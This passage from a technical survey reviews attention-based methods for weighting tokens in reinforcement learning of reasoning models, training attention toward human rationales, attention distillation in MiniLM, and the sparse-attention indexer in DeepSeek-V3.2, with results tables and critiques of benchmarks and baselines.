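Token 2 receives more attention, but token 3 carries more flow because most of the flow through token 2 also passes through token 3. If the answer gave no attention to token 3, both $h(3)$ and $f(3)$ would be zero.

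The rescaling also limits the effect of an attention sink at the start of the prompt. The sink dominates attention rollout, but in FlowTracer it starts with the same share of the flow as any other question token and cannot receive more. FlowTracer shares rollout's other weaknesses, since it ignores value vectors and averages the heads before tracing any path.

In training, FlowTracer gives a weight of 1.5 to the 40 percent of tokens with the highest throughput and 1 to the others.

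### Attention and gradients in the same training setup

Dong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of attention with gradients as token credit. They trained the same models on the same problems, always gave the selected tokens a weight of 1.5, and changed only the rule for selecting them. The table shows average accuracy on the same five sets of problems.

| Tokens with extra weight | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 8,000 tokens |
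|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Most uncertain predictions | 37.3 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
| Largest gradients | 36.7 | 46.3 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| Attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| FlowTracer | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Attention beat the gradient rule in all four settings, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The gradient rule did worse than random selection in two of them. In the deletion tests, by contrast, averaged attention often did much worse than gradients. But the two kinds of test measure different things, and the attention rule here uses selected heads rather than an average of all heads.

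Selection by attention beat random selection by 1.4, 2.5 and 1.7 points in the first three settings and matched it in the last, which used the larger model and longer responses. FlowTracer beat random selection in every setting, by 1.6 to 3.9 points.

The gradient rule is a weak representative of gradient methods. It ranks tokens by the size of a first-order gradient, whereas stronger methods measure the effect on a particular answer and take the actual input into account. GRAIL, a gradient method from the same month as FlowTracer, does both, but Dong and colleagues did not test it, and the GRAIL paper did not test attention. The two papers' scores can't be compared either, because they used different training problems, response lengths and benchmarks.

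FlowTracer's attention baseline also isn't the strongest available. Its 1,000-token scores match those of Li, Dong and colleagues' local rule on every benchmark. The two studies share several researchers and the same GRPO results, so their other scores are roughly comparable. The coupled rule scored 39.2 and 43.2 on the two models at 1,000 tokens, 0.2 below FlowTracer on each. On Qwen3-4B at 8,000 tokens, the gap was 1.3 points. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, FlowTracer scored 63.2 percent and the coupled rule 63.1 percent. Tracing paths through the graph may help with longer responses, but for short ones it adds almost nothing over the simpler coupled rule.

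Some of the baseline scores look like copying errors. Dong and colleagues also tested a rule based on correlations between tokens. The rule's five scores for Qwen3-4B at 1,000 tokens are identical to those for random selection, and its five scores at 8,000 tokens are identical to those for uncertain predictions. The rows for attention, gradients and FlowTracer don't have this problem.

### High-flow tokens and delimiters

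To test whether high-flow tokens matter, Dong and colleagues took Qwen3-4B's responses to 500 school mathematics problems and cut each one off at a random point. They then blocked attention to 20 percent of the earlier tokens and let the model finish.

| Blocked tokens | Final answer changed | Right answer became wrong, or wrong became right |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
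| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The model clearly relied more on the high-flow tokens. However, the test included no comparison with the tokens that receive the most attention, so it doesn't show that tracing the flow identifies important tokens better. High-flow tokens are often punctuation marks, line breaks, variable names and operators. Kobayashi and colleagues found that punctuation in BERT attracts attention but has short value vectors. If this also holds in Qwen3, some of the damage may come from redistributing a large amount of attention rather than from losing information, as when a cache eviction rule drops an attention sink.

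A token can also be important to later computation without being an important choice. The full stop at the end of a calculation may hold a summary of it, but the model could hardly have written anything else there. Reinforcement learning can only change how likely the model is to choose each token, so extra credit has little direct effect on a token that the model was almost certain to write. If the model gave the chosen token a probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's score before the softmax is $1 - p$. A weight of 1.5 therefore raises the update on this score from 0.5 to 0.75 (times the advantage) when $p$ is 0.5, but only from 0.01 to 0.015 when $p$ is 0.99.

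Weighting only delimiters nevertheless produced about three quarters of FlowTracer's gain on Qwen3-4B with 1,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues divided the tokens of each response into delimiters and content words, and applied the 40 percent rule to each group separately. GRPO averaged 37.1. Weighting only content words raised the average to 37.6, weighting only delimiters raised it to 38.8, and weighting both raised it to 39.4. Dong and colleagues did not report a run that gave extra weight to delimiters regardless of flow. If that worked equally well, developers could get most of the benefit from a list of punctuation marks, without computing attention.

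Dong and colleagues also tried using the flow values as weights, rather than only to pick tokens. The average fell to 28.7 because a few tokens carry most of the flow and dominated the updates. Compressing the values with a logarithm brought it back to 37.4, barely above GRPO. Raising the extra weight from 1.2 to 2.0 and 3.0 lowered the average from 38.2 to 33.3 and 29.7. The researchers conclude that flow is useful for ranking tokens but not for deciding how much credit each should get.

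### GRAIL's gradient weights

GRAIL, by Pala and colleagues, takes its gradient from the answer that the model actually gave, right or wrong. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ is the negative log-probability of that answer, the score of token $t$, with embedding $e_t$, is

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\rVert_2$$

GRAIL computes gradient times input, but takes the length of the vector of products instead of their sum. Its scores are therefore never negative and don't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

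These scores are as uneven as FlowTracer's, so Pala and colleagues take logarithms and rescale them. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log s_t$ in a response, the weight is

$$\gamma_t = 1 + 0.5\, \frac{\log s_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

with a minimum of 0.5 and a maximum of 5. A token one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 1.5. Some tokens follow fixed rules instead. The tokens of the final answer get the maximum weight of 5, while the markers around the answer and everything after it get 1.

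Across five models and six sets of mathematics problems, GRAIL scored an average of 3.60 points higher than a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The gains ranged from 2.55 points on a distilled Llama model to 4.32 on Qwen3-8B. Computing the weights lengthened training by 49 to 60 percent for the four models whose training times Pala and colleagues report.

Taking the gradient with respect to vectors deeper in the network lowered Qwen3-4B's average, from 58.2 with input embeddings to 56.0 with the first hidden layer, 55.1 with a middle layer and 53.4 with the second-to-last layer. GRPO scored 55.2, so the weights helped only when the gradient passed through most of the network. This fits the earlier findings on how layers mix information from different tokens.

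The experiments don't establish that the gradient produces the whole gain. Pala and colleagues report no run with random weights or with only the fixed weight of 5 on the final answer. They did compare GRAIL with OAR, another gradient method. OAR averaged 57.4 on Qwen3-4B, and on Qwen3-8B it averaged 55.8, below GRPO's 57.7. The choice of gradient method therefore matters a great deal, which is another reason not to draw general conclusions from Dong and colleagues' gradient baseline.

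GRAIL performs best with the two Qwen models when it uses the weights only in wrong responses and gives every token in correct responses a weight of 1.

| Responses in which GRAIL's weights apply | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Correct only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| All | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Wrong only | 58.9 | 62.0 |

The 3.60-point average includes these results, which come from applying the weights only to wrong responses. If the weights were applied to all responses, the gain on Qwen3-8B would be 1.1 points instead of 4.3.

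### How outcome-dependent weights can bias learning

Weights that differ between right and wrong responses can change what the model learns, not just how fast. Suppose at some point in a solution the model can write "so" or "thus", and either word leads to a correct answer half the time. The group's average reward is then 0.5. If the advantage is the reward minus this average, as in GRAIL, it is +0.5 for a correct response and −0.5 for a wrong one. With uniform credit, the expected update to each word's probability is zero.

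Now suppose that "so" gets a weight of 1.5 in wrong responses and 1 in correct ones, while "thus" always gets 1. Whenever the model writes "so", its expected push is

$$0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25 - 0.375 = -0.125$$

The expected push on "thus" is still zero. Training therefore makes "so" less likely, although the two words are equally good. More samples will not correct this bias. ABC's guarantee about the total reward doesn't cover weights of this kind.

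This could happen with FAI and FlowTracer because both depend on what the model writes after the token. A model that has made a mistake might keep attending to an earlier equation, which would raise that equation's FAI only in wrong responses. WAAD is less susceptible because it depends on how a position attends to earlier text, but which positions fall in the top 40 percent still depends on the whole response.

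GRAIL's wrong-only version builds in the same asymmetry. In the example, a token with weight $\gamma$ in wrong responses gets an expected push of $(1 - \gamma)/4$. This makes tokens with high scores less likely and tokens with low scores more likely, even if none of them affects the outcome. Even without this rule, Pala and colleagues found that the average weight in the middle part of the reasoning was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones. They suggest that the gradient identifies the mistakes. If so, the extra penalty is justified, but the averages would look much the same if the weights also penalized harmless tokens.

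The accuracy results show that such a bias, if it exists, doesn't necessarily outweigh the benefits, but they differ on which responses are best to reweight. In Li, Dong and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, the coupled rule scored 42.0 when applied only to correct responses, 40.8 when applied only to wrong ones and 43.2 when applied to both. GRAIL did best when it reweighted only wrong responses. Comparing the weights of the same token after the same text, across right and wrong continuations, would measure the bias directly, but none of these studies reports this.

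### Attention entropy

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, use the spread of a token's attention instead of its target. If position $t$ gives attention $a_{t,j}$ to each of the $N_t$ positions it can see, averaged over the heads of one layer, its normalized attention entropy is

$$H_t = -\frac{1}{\log N_t} \sum_j a_{t,j} \log a_{t,j}$$

This entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is spread evenly over all positions. Attention spread evenly over 4 of 16 positions gives 0.5. This study calls low-entropy tokens "anchors" (unrelated to the high-FAI anchors above) and high-entropy tokens "explorers".

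The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, along with the spread across repeated runs.

| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 ± 0.5 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7 ± 0.4 |
| 20% with the highest attention entropy | 22.1 ± 10.6 |
| All, with weights based on attention entropy in layer 8 | 37.4 ± 0.8 |
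| Same, with layer 20 | 37.2 ± 0.8 |
| Same, with layer 31 | 37.4 ± 0.8 |

Training on a random fifth of the tokens gave 98 percent of the accuracy of training on all of them, which means that much of the information in the updates is redundant. Training on the fifth with the highest or lowest attention entropy did worse than training on a random fifth. Five of the eight runs with high-entropy tokens collapsed. The other three averaged 35.8 and did especially well on AIME, scoring 12.3 percent compared with 5.8 percent for training on all tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the successful runs were picked out afterwards. Token position doesn't explain the pattern, because training on only the first or last fifth of each response failed in different ways.

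The best results came from keeping all the tokens but gradually shifting weight from low-entropy tokens to high-entropy ones, so that training would begin with stable updates and add the more volatile ones later. This raised the average from 34.4 to as much as 37.4, a gain several times larger than the spread between runs. It is the best-supported gain from attention-based credit in training on reasoning.

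The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain. With layer 20, reversing the schedule to run from high entropy to low changed the score from 37.2 to 36.9, a difference well within the spread. The order mattered on AIME, where the intended schedule scored 9.8 and the reverse 3.8, but the reverse did better on the other three benchmarks. The weights also lie between 0 and 1, so they reduce the average size of the updates, and the main results don't include a comparison with random weights on the same scale. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain depends on attention.

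FlowTracer's flow values failed as continuous weights, but continuous weights worked for this method and GRAIL, which both limit the weights' range. The failure therefore seems to come from FlowTracer's very uneven values, not from continuous weighting in general.

### Small benchmarks and single runs

Many of the reported gains come from very small sets of problems. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the two AIME sets have only 30 problems each but make up two fifths of the average, while MATH500, with 500 problems, makes up one fifth. For Qwen3-8B with 1,000 tokens, FlowTracer gained 3.7 and 4.5 points over GRPO on the AIME sets and 2.6 points on MATH500.

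Pala and colleagues sampled three answers to each problem, so their AIME scores are based on 90 answers. GRAIL's improvement from 36.7 to 47.8 percent with Qwen3-8B means 43 correct answers instead of 33. With OctoThinker-8B, accuracy rose from 2.2 to 4.4 percent, or from two correct answers to four.

They also report a significance test across all models and benchmarks, with $p = 1.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The test treats the 30 pairs of scores as independent, but all six benchmark scores for a model come from the same trained copy, so a lucky training run would raise several of them at once. With one listed random seed, there are only five independent comparisons, one per model. GRAIL won all five, which would happen about 3 percent of the time if each result were a coin toss.

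Neither Dong and colleagues nor Li, Dong and colleagues report the spread between repeated runs. If their runs vary roughly as much as those in the attention-entropy study, by 0.5 to 0.8 points, the difference between two runs will vary by about 0.7 to 1.1 points. FlowTracer's lead over attention was 0.8 to 2.1 points, and attention's lead over the gradient rule was 0.9 to 1.9. Any one of these gaps could be luck, but all four are less likely to point in the same direction by chance.

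Part of attention's lead over the gradient rule may reflect extra tuning. Dong and colleagues chose the share of tokens that gets extra weight by comparing results on the same benchmarks that they report. On Qwen3-8B with 1,000 tokens, FlowTracer scored 40.1 with 20 percent of the tokens, 43.4 with 40 percent and 40.2 with 60 percent. Only the 40 percent setting beat the attention baseline, which scored 41.3. The coupled rule also had an isolated peak at 40 percent. Li, Dong and colleagues also compared different heads, layers and attention windows on these benchmarks. Neither study reports a similar search for the gradient rule.

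The training curves in both studies make comparisons harder still. They show a running average that rises whenever a model reaches a new peak and never falls when the model gets worse. This favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more, because they reach higher peaks even if their typical accuracy is the same.

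## Training models to match a given attention pattern

The methods in the last two sections use attention to decide how much each token counts in training. Developers also put attention into the loss by choosing a target distribution over tokens and training the model's attention weights towards it. The target may come from people who marked the relevant words, or from a larger model. It may also be the model's own attention, which a small added component learns to predict so that the model can read fewer tokens.

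Most of these losses use squared error or KL divergence. If $p_j$ is the target share of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its share under the distribution in training, then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, a) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{a_j}$$

This divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows without limit as the weight on a token with a positive target approaches zero. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, also defines the reverse, $\text{KL}(a \,\|\, p)$, which mainly penalizes weight on tokens outside the target.

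### Human rationales and accuracy

A human rationale is the set of words that an annotator gives as the reason for a label. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on sentence pairs from SNLI with rationales for each pair. They added a penalty on the attention $a_{hj}$ that the classification token gives to token $j$ in the last layer:

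$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_j (a_{hj} - d_j)^2$$

The target $d_j$ is the same for every marked token and zero for the rest. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the annotator explained the contradiction with the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". These words match four tokens across the two sentences, so each of those tokens has a target of 0.25. Applying the penalty to three heads worked better than applying it to all 12.

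The table shows accuracy averaged over 25 training runs. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence. The last three datasets come from outside SNLI.

| | Ordinary training | With the attention penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 |

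The gains are small but statistically significant on every dataset except ANLI, where accuracy fell slightly. They also depend on which words the annotators marked. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, accuracy dropped to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, lower than with ordinary training. Few studies of token credit included such a direct control. On DeBERTa, a stronger model, the penalty raised SNLI accuracy by only 0.10 points.

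The improvement on SNLI-hard probably came from the model attending more to the first sentence. In ordinary training, the classification token gave only 23 percent of its last-layer attention to the first sentence and the separator after it, which is consistent with a model guessing from the second sentence. With the penalty on all heads, that share rose to 51 percent. Attention to the first sentence also rose in the layer below, from 31 to 54 percent, although the penalty did not apply there.

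Later results vary much more. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested a similar penalty on four models and 14 task settings, with three training runs each. Average performance improved in 6 of the 14 settings for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. Judging by the confidence intervals, only 10 of these 27 gains were consistent, five of them on BERT and none on GPT-Neo. The clearest benefit was on topics outside the training data, where BERT's F1 score for recognizing arguments rose by 14 percent, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo, the two left-to-right models, gained nothing on this task with either new or familiar topics.

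Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, likewise found that the effect depended on the model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on 2,762 news sentences in which experts had marked the biased phrases. The penalty helped RoBERTa-large, which reached the best F1 score, 0.863, while the other models gained less or got slightly worse.

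### Whether trained attention is more faithful

After this training, the attention weights match human rationales much better, which makes them more plausible. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) also report faithfulness measures in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They penalized a single head in BERT's layer 8 and compared its attention with that of an ordinary BERT classifier from earlier work.

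| | Ordinary attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on hate speech labels | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| Overlap with human rationales | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Overlap with the rationales rose fourfold, but removing the highlighted words changed the prediction slightly less than before. Sufficiency improved, meaning the highlighted words alone supported the prediction better. Sufficiency could improve simply because people mark words that are offensive in any context, and such words trigger the label whether or not the trained head contributes to the decision.

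Other results suggest that the head's pattern has little connection with the decision. Raising the penalty strength from 0 to 100 increased the overlap from 0.019 to 0.572, while F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 with no steady trend. Eilertsen and colleagues also found an overlap of about 0.54 or 0.55 whichever head in layer 8 they trained. Heads usually do different things, so if each can learn the human pattern with almost no loss of accuracy, the pattern is little help in understanding how the classifier works.

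Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this more directly by scoring words in the same models with attribution methods that the loss had not targeted. If training makes a classifier rely on the marked words, these methods should also score those words higher. They trained classifiers on short film reviews and measured agreement with human rationales by AUC, the percentage of pairs of marked and unmarked words in which the marked word scores higher. Random scores would give an AUC of 50.

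The experiments use two training objectives. The usual one adds the attention penalty to the classification loss. The constrained one minimizes the classification loss while keeping the penalty close to the lowest value reachable in training. The table gives averages over 15 runs. The first four columns show AUC on short reviews, and the last two show F1 on short reviews and on longer film reviews from another dataset.

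| Scores that the loss targets | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | DecompX | F1, short reviews | F1, longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 94.36 | 91.01 |
| Attention, usual objective | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 94.33 | 93.10 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 94.45 | 90.59 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 91.11 | 89.56 |
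| Gradient times input, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.59 | 75.80 |

Training last-layer attention to match a given pattern changed almost nothing except that attention. ALTI (not shown in the table) rose from 59.0 to 64.5, but DecompX and gradient times input did not change. Earlier layers have already mixed information from different words, so a transformer can match the target pattern without changing which words it uses. Pruthi and colleagues had trained models to do this deliberately, but here it happened without any intent to mislead.

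Performance on the longer reviews still improved under the usual objective. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of this gain came from fewer training runs generalizing badly, and that agreement with rationales didn't predict which models would do well on new data. A rationale penalty can therefore improve a classifier and make its attention map more convincing without making the map more accurate.

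When training targeted attention rollout instead, every method's scores agreed better with the rationales, which suggests that the model did come to rely more on the marked words. But F1 fell by about three points on short reviews, apparently because the unmarked words had carried useful information. The study covers one model and one task, and none of its comparison methods shows perfectly what a model used. Still, if the model had come to rely on different words, at least one of DecompX and gradient times input would probably have shown the change.

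*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample from image models. Hundal and colleagues trained classifiers to keep their heatmaps inside the object's outline. The heatmaps are not attention weights but come from Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score. The training adds a loss of $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the average heatmap value inside the outline and $\beta$ is the average outside it. On photographs of pets, the overlap between a vision transformer's heatmaps and the outlines reached 80.2 percent, compared with 3.2 percent when training used rough outlines from another model. Hundal and colleagues also report that faithfulness was over 35 percent higher than with recent methods, with similar or better accuracy.

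One possible reason is that a gradient-based map depends on both the class score and the features, so it is harder to change without changing the prediction. Another is that an object's outline contains most of the evidence for its class, but a few marked words may not contain all the evidence for a text's label. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Copying attention and value relations from a larger model

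In distillation, a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, trained small versions of BERT to copy the teacher's last layer. For each of the $H$ heads and each of the $n$ positions in a text, the student's row of attention weights $A^S_{h,i}$ should match the teacher's row $A^T_{h,i}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{Hn} \sum_{h,i} \text{KL}\left(A^T_{h,i} \,\|\, A^S_{h,i}\right)$$

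A second loss compares the value vectors. Student and teacher may have value vectors of different lengths, which rules out a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues instead compute how similar each value vector is to the others in the same head,

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(v_i \cdot v_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a value vector, and apply the same KL loss to these rows. Rotating all the value vectors together leaves $R$ unchanged, so the student can store the same relations in different directions.

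The table shows results for a student with six layers and vectors half as long as the teacher's. SQuAD 2.0 tests question answering, MNLI tests sentence inference and SST-2 tests sentiment.

| What the student copies | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's word predictions | 67.9 | 79.6 | 89.8 |
| Attention weights | 71.0 | 80.9 | 89.9 |
| Attention weights and value vectors, squared error | 71.4 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
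| Attention weights and value relations | 72.4 | 82.2 | 91.0 |

Students that copied only attention scored 3.1 points higher on question answering than students that copied predictions, but only 0.1 points higher on sentiment. This fits the earlier evidence that attention matters more when a task relates one text to another. Copying value relations as well added 1.1 to 1.4 points on all three tasks, and 1.0 to 2.0 points for students with three or four layers. No student in the ablations copied only value relations, so the results don't show how much copying attention adds once the value relations match.

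*MiniLMv2* (2020), a follow-up by the same developers, stopped training students to match the teacher's query-key relations, which produce the attention weights. Its students instead copy the teacher's relations among queries, among keys and among values. Adding the remaining combinations, including queries with keys, improved most tasks but took more computation, so the final method leaves them out. Good distillation therefore doesn't require an explicit loss on the attention weights.

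Even when the student's attention closely matches the teacher's, the two models may not use the same input words, because the vector at a given position may contain a different mixture of words in the student's six layers than in the teacher's 12.

Recent work on image models copies attention's output instead of its weights. In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) replaced attention in selected layers of vision transformers with recurrent networks or Mamba modules, which have no attention weights, and trained the replacements to match the original outputs by squared error. The model lost less accuracy when the replaced layers had attention concentrated on few tokens. With three late layers replaced, the model kept its accuracy and ran up to an estimated 1.71 times faster. As the proofs about identifiability would suggest, a replacement can reproduce a layer's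 output without reproducing its attention weights.

### Token selectors trained on full attention

Training a component to match a model's attention can also reduce computation when the model runs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds a small component called an indexer to a large language model. For each new token, the indexer scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is under 2 percent of a 128,000-token text. The indexer selects again for every new token, so skipped tokens remain available, unlike tokens removed by cache eviction.

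The indexer has several heads of its own. Its score for earlier token $s$ at position $t$ is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j} \max\left(0,\; q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\right)$$

where $q_{t,j}$ is the query of indexer head $j$, $k_s$ is a key that all indexer heads share, and $w_{t,j}$ is a weight computed from the current token. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but with few heads and low-precision numbers, so each comparison takes much less work than in the main attention.

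Training has two stages. In the warm-up, the model keeps its full attention, and every parameter outside the indexer stays fixed. The target $p_{t,s}$ is the main attention from position $t$ to token $s$, summed over heads and rescaled to sum to 1. The indexer minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \sum_t \text{KL}\left(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I_t)\right)$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $I_{t,s}$ is the indexer's share for the token minus the target share. If the indexer gives a token 0.5 and the main attention gives it 0.7, training raises the score. The warm-up ran for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens.

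The second stage switches on the selection and trains the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens. The language-modelling loss now updates only the main model, and the KL loss updates only the indexer. The indexer therefore learns to imitate attention rather than learning directly which tokens would improve the next prediction.

In this stage, the KL loss covers only the selected tokens. If the indexer leaves out a useful token, the loss doesn't correct that token's score at that position, and a close match within the selection doesn't show that the right tokens were selected. The indexer's initial selections are therefore important. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that poor early selections weaken both the main model and the indexer's target, and that a run with a short full-attention warm-up did better on short texts and on long-text retrieval. *LatentIndex* (2026) also uses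 a full-attention warm-up before this stage, for selectors that share computation across layers.

Computing the target requires the full attention weights, which fused kernels discard. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) processes a limited set of layers and query rows in chunks, so the weights never have to be in memory all at once.

DeepSeek-AI compared DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the first version with the indexer, to the full-attention model it came from. The two performed similarly on standard benchmarks and had close ratings in ChatbotArena, where people choose between answers. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts. Reading so few tokens therefore caused no substantial loss, although the extra training on almost a trillion tokens may have offset some damage from the selection.

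Averaged attention was among the weakest scores in several deletion tests, but it works here partly because the indexer selects as many as 2,048 tokens. Since the shares sum to 1, fewer than 2,048 tokens can have a share above 1/2,048, or about 0.05 percent, and a perfect indexer would select all of them. In a layer with 100 heads, a token that gets 10 percent of one head's attention and none from the others has a share of 0.1 percent, so it would still be selected. The indexer also has to predict only one layer's attention for one token, while a saliency score has to account for all the layers that lead to an answer.

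*Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) includes two reference models to measure how much error comes from the indexer itself. One uses full attention, and the other selects tokens by their true summed attention. A gap between them would come from reading fewer tokens, and any further loss when using the indexer would come from its mistakes. Neither reference tests whether a target that included value vectors would select better tokens.

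Selectors can also learn without copying attention weights. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) treats selection as a search problem. Training raises the scores of stored entries needed for later text and lowers the scores of others. It keeps the stored keys fixed and updates less than 0.1 percent of the model's parameters, which takes one hour on a single GPU.

With sparse selection, the main attention at a given position and layer cannot read a token that the indexer skips. The token's zero weight therefore reliably shows that the main attention did not use it there, although the token may still affect the answer through other positions.
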